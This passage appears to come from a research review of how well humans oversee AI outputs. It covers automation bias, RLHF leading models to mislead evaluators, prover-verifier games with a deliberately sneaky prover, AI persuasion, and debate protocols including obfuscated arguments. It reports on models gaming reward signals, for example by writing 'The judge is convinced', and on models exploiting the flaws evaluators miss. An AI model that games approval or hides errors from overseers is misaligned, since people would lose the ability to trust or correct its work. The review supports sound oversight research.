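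One likely reason is that much of the guidance was poor. *Confirmation bias* reports that experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggested research questions would point a non-expert in a helpful direction. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. The same model wrote both the wrong answers and the guidance, so the same weaknesses may have affected both.

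People became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, with the odds they gave it growing by about twice as large a factor from start to finish. But several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for its answer. One, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

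Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, so it isn't obvious that these people made a mistake. Suppose someone starts out 75% confident in an answer, and their research would expose one in five wrong answers and never count against a right one. If they find nothing, their confidence should rise to 79%. Across many wrong answers, however, their average confidence should fall to 63%, because it would rise to 79% four times out of five and drop to zero the other time.

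Average confidence in the wrong answers rose in the experiment. People therefore seem to have misread what they found, perhaps because they overestimated how likely they were to notice a mistake. But there were only 12 wrong answers, and the online evidence on several of them may have happened to be misleading.

The researchers attribute the rise to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A related idea is *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. According to the report, automation bias in aviation and monitoring leads people to act on wrong advice and overlook problems that a system fails to flag. The experiment doesn't show which bias caused the rise. To find out, researchers could have some people do the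 same research before they see the model's answer.

The nearest thing to that comparison comes from ten people who researched the questions without AI help. They averaged 73%, so research alone, the model alone and the two together all gave about the same accuracy. Their scores varied a lot, with two people scoring 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, and two others scoring 50% and 58%.

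A person's separate judgement would be useful even if the person is no more accurate than the model. If a researcher who is right 73% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time made mistakes independently, they would agree on about 62% of the questions, and 89% of those shared answers would be right. When they disagreed, each would be right about half the time, so a supervisor would know which questions to send to an expert. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because both would tend to fail on the hardest questions. People who see the model's answer before making their own judgement also lose much of this benefit.

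Non-experts may also stop admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer difficult questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, so unsurprisingly, people with access to it were right only about a third as often as those without it. More worryingly, they almost never declined to answer, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors helped, but people with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

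### Earlier results on people and models together

In the most encouraging early result, from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a model scored higher than the model did alone and higher than they did unaided. The last row of the table is a calculation, explained below.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
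| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Answering what they know and copying the rest | 76% | 72% |

People in this experiment learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which tactics worked. Real overseers would not have that help. Participants could also be overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

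*Confirmation bias* reanalyses the transcripts and suggests that the exam results may simply reflect people answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and a replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This is weak evidence by itself, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people used.

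A rough calculation makes the explanation more plausible. The questions had four options, so people who scored 57% alone could have known 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had instead copied the model on the rest, and it was right 57% of the time, they would have scored 76%, almost exactly their actual score. The close match is partly luck, since the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. But the calculation shows that people could have gained this much without evaluating any arguments. Their advantage over the model would vanish once it could answer every question they could.

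The same calculation for the story questions gives 72%, below the actual 77%. The reanalysis found no link between accuracy and conversation length on these questions. Participants said they checked the model's claims by asking it for quotations and then searching the story for them.

Bowman's result was also unusual for its time. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

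Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design and the same AI accuracy on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who know more than the AI are also better at deciding when to overrule it, which would mean that the people who most need a model's help are the least able to supervise it.

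Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, humans and AI working together did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figure may be off.

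People can still improve on a more accurate AI's results if they judge only the cases where it is least confident. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system fact-check 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right on 87.7% and a majority vote of people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when people also saw the evidence the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the AI too much.

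This method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues tried it on a wider range of tasks and raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence did not reliably identify those items. In the deception detection tests, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at this. Using human help only when the AI is unsure would also miss any deception that the AI was confident about.

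### Whether it is rational to defer

People in the conversation experiment would have scored higher by copying the model, so deferring to it is arguably rational. People routinely defer to doctors and calculators. Jain and colleagues note that over-reliance is often a rational trade-off, because checking takes effort and usually changes nothing.

Always agreeing with a model that is usually right makes sense for someone who only wants an answer, but not for someone whose job is to find out how reliable the model is. A judge who does this will approve every answer whether the model is right 75% of the time or 40%. Their miss rate is 100%, and a supervisor can learn nothing about the model from their approval. In the experiments, the 75% figure came from comparing the model's answers with an answer key, not from asking the participants.

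Partial deference is nearly as bad for this purpose. At the error rates from the conversation experiment, people would approve about 77% of the answers from a model that is right 75% of the time. If the model's accuracy fell to 60%, they would still approve about 74%, so a supervisor who watched only the approval rate would hardly notice the drop.

A model's good record also covers only the kinds of question that people have been able to check, and its average accuracy does not show where the remaining errors are. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. If that is right, the last 5% of a strong model's errors will be harder to spot than GPT-3.5's were, and the miss rates measured here are too low for strong models.

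Deference makes least sense when the question is whether the system can be trusted. *Confirmation bias* gives the example of someone deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. This person knows that the model is usually right about other things, and may work for an organisation that hopes the claim is true. Mathematicians who accept a doubtful step because of its author's reputation are at least relying on a record in mathematics, but a model's good record in law and medicine is little evidence of whether it is honest about its goals.

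Paying judges for accuracy does not solve this, because a judge who is unsure earns most by agreeing with a model that is usually right. A better scheme would pay judges for rejecting wrong answers and deduct money for rejecting right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, for example, a judge could earn $3 for each wrong answer rejected and lose $1 for each right answer rejected. A judge who always agreed would earn nothing, and one who always rejected would earn nothing on average. Judges could make money only by telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone would still need an answer key to calculate the pay.

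## Evaluators judging models trained on human approval

The people in those experiments judged models that weren't being trained on their verdicts. But developers do train models on human verdicts, which can make a validator's errors more common. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict those judgements. The developers then adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher.

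If the first model is right on a share a of questions, people with miss rate m and false rejection rate f approve

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m

of its answers. Training can increase this share by making more answers right, but also by raising the miss rate. If a is 50%, m is 40% and f is 20%, people approve 60% of answers. Ten more points of correctness would add four points of approval, while ten more points on the miss rate would add five. The second route may also be much easier if the questions are too hard for the model.

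Training on human approval can unintentionally raise the miss rate, because people overlook some kinds of error more than others. A model can gain approval by making more of the errors that people tend to overlook and fewer of the ones they usually catch.

### Approval before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) was the first paper to systematically measure this effect on human evaluators. In its reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 paid evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to judge the answer. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

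The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. For the programming task, they rewarded answers that passed two simple tests, which predicted the evaluators' verdicts fairly well.

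| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The miss rates before and after training cover the same questions, because they include only those the model got wrong both times.

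If evaluators had only become more willing to accept wrong answers, approval and the error rate would have risen by the same amount. In programming, they rose by almost exactly the same amount. In reading with the task-specific reward, the error rate rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0, so evaluators must also have rejected more right answers. Their final error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing, though "not sure" counted as a rejection.

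The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. However, the programming task had only ten evaluators, and its result was barely statistically significant.

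Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. These models gave correct answers more often and the miss rate rose much less, so the flawed reward seems to have caused most of the effect. But evaluators on the reading task often said they were unsure, because this training had not improved the arguments.

### Flaws in the training

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind the experiment. The training software cut the stories to less than a tenth of their average length, and GPT-4o rated more than 85% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward model was not given the story, so it could not assess whether an answer was correct. The model being trained therefore had little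 chance of learning to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward, but they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no gain. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended partly on the older model or on having it answer without reasoning first.

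According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators also lack the time to check everything. Wen's team didn't explain this choice in the original paper. The programming task was less affected, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

The critics did not repeat the human study, and its finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands. But the critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. In the reading task, the model could rarely find the right answer and the reward could not detect it. The reward's limitation resembles oversight across a large capability gap, but a far more capable model could often find the right answer, and giving it might be the easiest way to win approval.

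Other training experiments support Wen's general conclusion, though they don't measure how well people check. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while misleading language became more common. *RLHS* (2025) reports that satisfaction rose during training while the advice became less useful. Basing the ratings on the advice's simulated outcomes reduced the problem. That remedy suits advice about what to buy, because the buyer soon finds out whether it was good, but it is less useful for a proof, which may have no consequences that would expose an error.

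### Training a model to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check, a property they call *legibility*. They set up a game with three roles, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

- The *verifier* is a small model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct.
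- The *helpful prover* is a much larger model that earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
- The *sneaky prover* is the same large model with different instructions, and earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

In each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions that included those from earlier rounds, then trained the provers against it. The verifier could therefore learn from flaws that earlier verifiers had missed, which a fixed reward model cannot do. The aim was a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct work and has a low miss rate even on solutions written to mislead it.

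The researchers then tested whether solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, and were left with 15,983 judgements after excluding four people who did no better than chance.

A model trained only to get correct answers became good at the problems, but people judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, and the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the original model. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

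Human accuracy here combines missed errors and false rejections, so it doesn't show how much the miss rate fell. People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions, however, fell over the rounds, which suggests the same training also produces flawed solutions that are harder to catch. This result comes from a pilot with only ten people, who judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. If it holds, an overseer benefits from the game only if the model they are using is playing the helpful role.

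The size of the verifier also mattered. The game worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues say that poorly chosen settings might explain both failures, but they also suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the task, which would be a problem for oversight across a very large capability gap.

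Wen's and Kirchner's results are compatible because Kirchner's main reward always depended on whether the answer was correct. When Kirchner's team rewarded the verifier's approval alone, the early verifiers were easy to exploit, and the share of correct solutions fell below 20%. Known answers are therefore an important part of the method, but an overseer doesn't have them for a new problem. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers would stay legible on others, but they did not test this.

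The legibility tax may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. This improved legibility without reducing accuracy, but the paper leaves human evaluation to future work. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that legibility measures based on human or strong-model annotations are less relevant when the reader is much weaker than the author.

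No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated either human experiment with a current model. Wen's team used models with seven billion parameters, and Kirchner's used the GPT-4 family. Today's models are far more capable than both, so either effect may be much larger or smaller now.

### Length and confident wording

Recent experiments test what sways people who read AI-written text, but do not train a model on their reactions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 online workers each read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text, then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had planted an error in some explanations.

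| Explanation | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Leaves out an important step | 39.4% |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% |
| Invents a detail | 66.3% |

Readers overlooked about 61% of missing steps and about a third of the other two kinds of error. At these rates, a reader's acceptance multiplies the odds that an explanation is sound by only 1.4 if the likely flaw is a missing step, compared with 2.7 if it is a contradiction. The missing steps resemble the gaps that students overlooked in short proofs. Annotators judged that 97.5% of the edited explanations still read coherently, so readers could not rely on clumsy writing to spot errors.

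The researchers also varied how certain the wording sounded. Confident wording cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, which would lower a 50% chance of reporting one to about 38%. This estimate covers sound explanations as well as flawed ones, so part of the effect may be fewer false alarms. Readers' agreement with the judgement and their stated trust in the system hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only those ratings would not have noticed that people were reporting fewer errors.

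Length has a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more likely to be correct. People judged the answers more accurately when the wording reflected the model's own confidence. This change is easy to make, but it helps only if the model's confidence is reliable and its developers want readers to see it.

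Even a short explanation can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. When the model was wrong and gave an explanation, only 17.2% of people's own answers were correct. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that showing people a model's stated confidence along with its answer did not make them significantly more accurate but made them more overconfident.

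Automatic judges can be more easily swayed than people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that AI evaluators preferred the more flattering of two responses about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Reward models also liked jargon and vague statements more than people did. A model trained with such a judge may pick up habits that annoy human readers. Those habits would be easier to notice than the effect Wen measured, which fooled the human evaluators too.

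### Persuasion is different from a failed check

AI systems can now out-persuade very skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points relative to a chat about something else. AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

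The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

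These results don't give a miss rate. A policy question has no answer key, and someone who learns 37 relevant facts may be right to change their mind. Participants were asked to discuss the policy, not to look for errors. The closest measure of whether they noticed errors was a question about whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This is worrying, but a participant might believe that a claim is wrong without thinking that anyone lied.

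The result still suggests that validators should control the pace. An AI author can produce claims faster than anyone can check them, and readers who cannot keep up may treat the quantity as a sign of strength. The validator could instead take one claim at a time and refuse to continue until it is settled. For proofs, this would work better than a strict word limit, which might lead the author to leave out warrants that a reader needs.

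### Hurried and non-expert judges

A fair objection is that Wen and Kirchner measured what people miss in a hurry. More time would remove much of the difficulty, as it would with Bowman's timed story questions. The answer key for Wen's reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and most adults could check grade-school mathematics if they had more than 45 seconds.

Wen's evaluators had the same time limit before and after the model was trained, so time pressure alone cannot explain why the miss rate rose, but it may explain why the rise was so large. Someone with an hour could compare every claim with the passage and would be swayed much less by how convincing the argument sounded. But real feedback is often hurried too. Wen and colleagues note that the public ratings developers use often come from anonymous people who spend about a minute on each. Anyone supervising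 a system that writes faster than people read will also be short of time.

The other objection is that experts would do better. Wen's team dropped the weakest candidates after a trial, keeping 35 of 45 for reading and 10 of 20 for programming, but did not require evaluators to be specialists. Specialists would probably start with a much lower miss rate. That rate might not stay low if developers trained a model on the specialists' verdicts, and no study seems to have tested this.

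A low average miss rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose specialists miss 2% of most kinds of flaw but 62% of one unusual kind, which makes up a tenth of all flaws. They miss 8% of flaws overall. If training shifted all of a model's remaining errors to the unusual kind, the miss rate would rise to 62%, even though the specialists were as skilled and careful as before.

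## Human judges of debates between AI systems

Training a model on human verdicts can teach it which flaws people overlook. A second model rewarded for exposing those flaws could point them out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this approach, called debate, in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The judge needs to check only the step on which the two sides end up disagreeing, rather than the whole argument.

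Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,000. Her opponent, Bob, says it doesn't, and the judge has time for only about ten additions.

1. Alice states a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to 50,000.
2. If 50,000 is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too. Bob picks that half.
3. Alice splits it in the same way. After ten rounds, a single number is left.
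4. The judge looks at the list to see whether Alice stated that number correctly.

If Alice's total is wrong and Bob can add, he can always lead her to a number she has misstated, but he can't do this if her total is right and she answers honestly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The two systems' dispute might narrow to one function, then to a library that the function calls, and finally to which version of the library is installed. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

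In most experiments the debaters exchange a few short speeches, so it is up to them to narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. The usual comparison is with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for a single answer that may be wrong, and the judge can ask it questions.

### Stories that the judge could not read

Parrish and colleagues reported the first results in two 2022 papers. They found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

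Later experiments gave the debaters a story and hid it from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), skilled people played the debaters, and judges chose the right answer more often with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as the debater, and human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk looking back on these experiments, Julian Michael says that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning.

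Debate suits questions about a text hidden from the judge, because the judge lacks only facts. A consultant defending the wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, and the judge can't tell whether such a passage exists. In Michael's experiment, judges failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies they judged wrongly. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote the passage that refutes the wrong answer.

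An opposing debater helps less when the judge has all the facts but is worse at reasoning, because the opponent can only supply another argument, which the judge may not be able to follow. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) examined 12 debates about logic problems in which their best AI judge had chosen the wrong answer. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw, but the judge failed to use it.

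Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage in Khan's experiment shrinks when the judge can read the story. So some of the benefit probably came from finding evidence rather than better checking. Their own experiments used AI judges that could see everything. One model solved a coding or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. In three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, the critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in false rejections.

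In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked less when a critic was present, and treated the critic's objections as statements to summarise rather than claims to check. Five pairings are too few to settle when debate works, but it makes sense that human judges would also need a critic who knows something they don't, and would also need to check for themselves.

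Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. If that holds generally, debate may offer little beyond an ordinary AI critic. Longer exchanges may matter more when developers train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on an AI judge's verdicts. A model trained without an opponent learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced". When they deliberately weakened the judge, letting the first debater answer its critic almost made up for the weakness.

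Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, grouped judges by whether they held mainstream or sceptical views before reading debates about COVID-19 and climate change. Many people have firm opinions on those subjects, whereas someone supervising an AI system's work in an unfamiliar field is more likely to have a vague impression, which may be wrong.

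### Ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues tested that situation with ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement about a topic, and then between two more specific ones. About half began with the false general belief. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Each copy defended one of the specific statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants were not allowed to look anything up.

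In one pair of statements about American policy in the 1970s, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. One debater pointed to Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that no working aircraft had existed to ban. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this, but other judges can only choose between two confident assertions.

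| What the judges did | Judgements | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% |
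| Majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Carro and colleagues report 507 participants, but the five groups of people in the table add up to 493. Only the gains in the first row and the two voting rows are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

In the first row, 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Only 23 people changed their answers, 19 of them from wrong to right. More people started out wrong than right, so random changes would have produced 13 or 14 improvements out of 23. People therefore do seem to have learned something from the debates. In consultancy, 16 people changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

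Despite the 16-point gain, this row alone doesn't show that people who had read a debate did better than chance. Each question had two answers, so guessing would get about 50% right, or 46 out of 92, and these people got 53. With so few people, their true rate of correct answers could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%.

The two groups who later took part in discussions had answered the same kind of question after reading the same kind of debate, so they can be added to the first row. Of the 324 people in the combined group, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% afterwards. The later score is better than chance, and the combined result is probably a fairer estimate of the debate's effect, since the people in the first row had an unusually low starting score. But if a developer trained a model on these verdicts, about four rewards in ten would go to the debater defending the false statement.

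Debate most helped people whose general belief was wrong, but they still scored below chance afterwards. Of the 45 such people in the first row, 9 were right before the debate and 20 were right after it. Among the 47 who began with the correct belief, the number who were right rose from 29 to 33.

The choice of topics may also have inflated the gain. In all ten, the true general statement is that scientists or engineers have achieved something or are making progress on it, and the false one denies this. A debate that only made people more willing to believe in new technology would therefore have raised their scores. Including some topics where the claim of achievement or progress is false would show how large this effect is.

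Among people who read a debate in the first experiment or before a discussion with others, judgements made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time. A supervisor could act on those judgements and send the rest to someone else, although a more persuasive debater might also learn to make people confident.

### Votes, discussions and AI judges

The researchers simulated votes by grouping people in threes who had read the same debate and counting the answers they had already given. A weighted vote, which gives confident people more influence, was right in two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority vote. Both results are close to the 63% accuracy expected from a majority vote of three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time.

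Voting works less well when the members share a mistake. The weighted vote was right in 31 of the 36 groups where most members began with the correct general belief, but in only 16 of the 36 where most began with the false one.

Discussion did not help people either. After talking for three to ten minutes with a coordinator present, 79 of the 127 people were right, compared with 80 before. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A supervisor who saw only that a panel had discussed a question and become more confident would be misled into thinking its answers had improved.

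Results with AI judges, all older models, were mixed. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges already knew many of the answers, so debates could help them less. When Khan and colleagues hid the story from their AI judges, the judges had more to gain from debate, but human judges still did better.

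To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold the false general belief. Debate did not correct Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. This might reflect how a model follows instructions more than how it weighs arguments, since its instructions were both to keep to its assigned view and to give that view up for a good enough reason.

Panels of AI judges tended to conform. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion tended to favour correct answers. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personas, and the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the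 effect of mixing personas.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat, but not much, weaker than the debaters. That could explain why debate did not help Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close to the debaters in ability, or small models such as Gemma-3-4B, which may be too weak to evaluate the arguments. It fits the human results less well, because people presumably faced the largest gap in ability and still benefited. However, people and small AI models differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not vary the gap separately from those differences.

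### Flaws that neither side can find

In the addition example, Bob could find the wrong half by adding it up. An *obfuscated argument* is so large or intricate that neither debater can find the flaw, even if both know there is one. People ran into this problem in practice before anyone had a theory of it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes earlier OpenAI studies in which dishonest human debaters could win with such arguments or with ambiguous language.

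Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, some whole number from 2 to 89 would divide it, so she splits that range into intervals and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Bob picks the interval containing 83 and wins, because 83 × 97 = 8,051.

Now suppose the number has hundreds of digits and is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test can show that it is not prime without revealing what divides it, so both debaters know Alice is wrong. But nobody knows a fast way to find the divisors of such numbers, and a widely used encryption system depends on this. If Alice splits the range into ten intervals and Bob has to guess, he has one chance in ten of picking the right one. After five rounds, he has one chance in 100,000. The debate almost always ends at an interval that contains no divisor,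 and Alice wins.

If the judge sided with Bob whenever he insisted that there must be a flaw somewhere, the judge would wrongly reject sound arguments instead of missing errors, because a dishonest Bob can say the same about any sound argument. In this case the judge could also run the quick test, but most subjects have no such test.

An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and others avoids the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. For a large program, that means documenting every piece of code so fully that each plausible objection already has an answer. The protocol therefore loses most of the appeal of debate, which was that nobody had to produce or read the full argument.

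### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol, Bob only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the *prover*, gives her answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
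4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.
5. Alice gains if Bob was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if he was wrong in the other direction. The size of the error sets the size of the reward.

Suppose that Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older protocol, Bob would have to guess which one is false and would usually lose. In the newer one, he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one, says that 90% is too low, and a person settles it, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can also say that her overall answer is wrong without contradicting himself, since he expects one of the subclaims to be false.

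Even with a correct answer, an honest Alice can win only if she knows whether each subclaim is true and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If the argument is not stable, Bob could defeat it, even if it is sound, by being slightly pessimistic about every subclaim. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing.

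The paper gives the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps is much more delicate, with a ρ of 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the proof fails every time.

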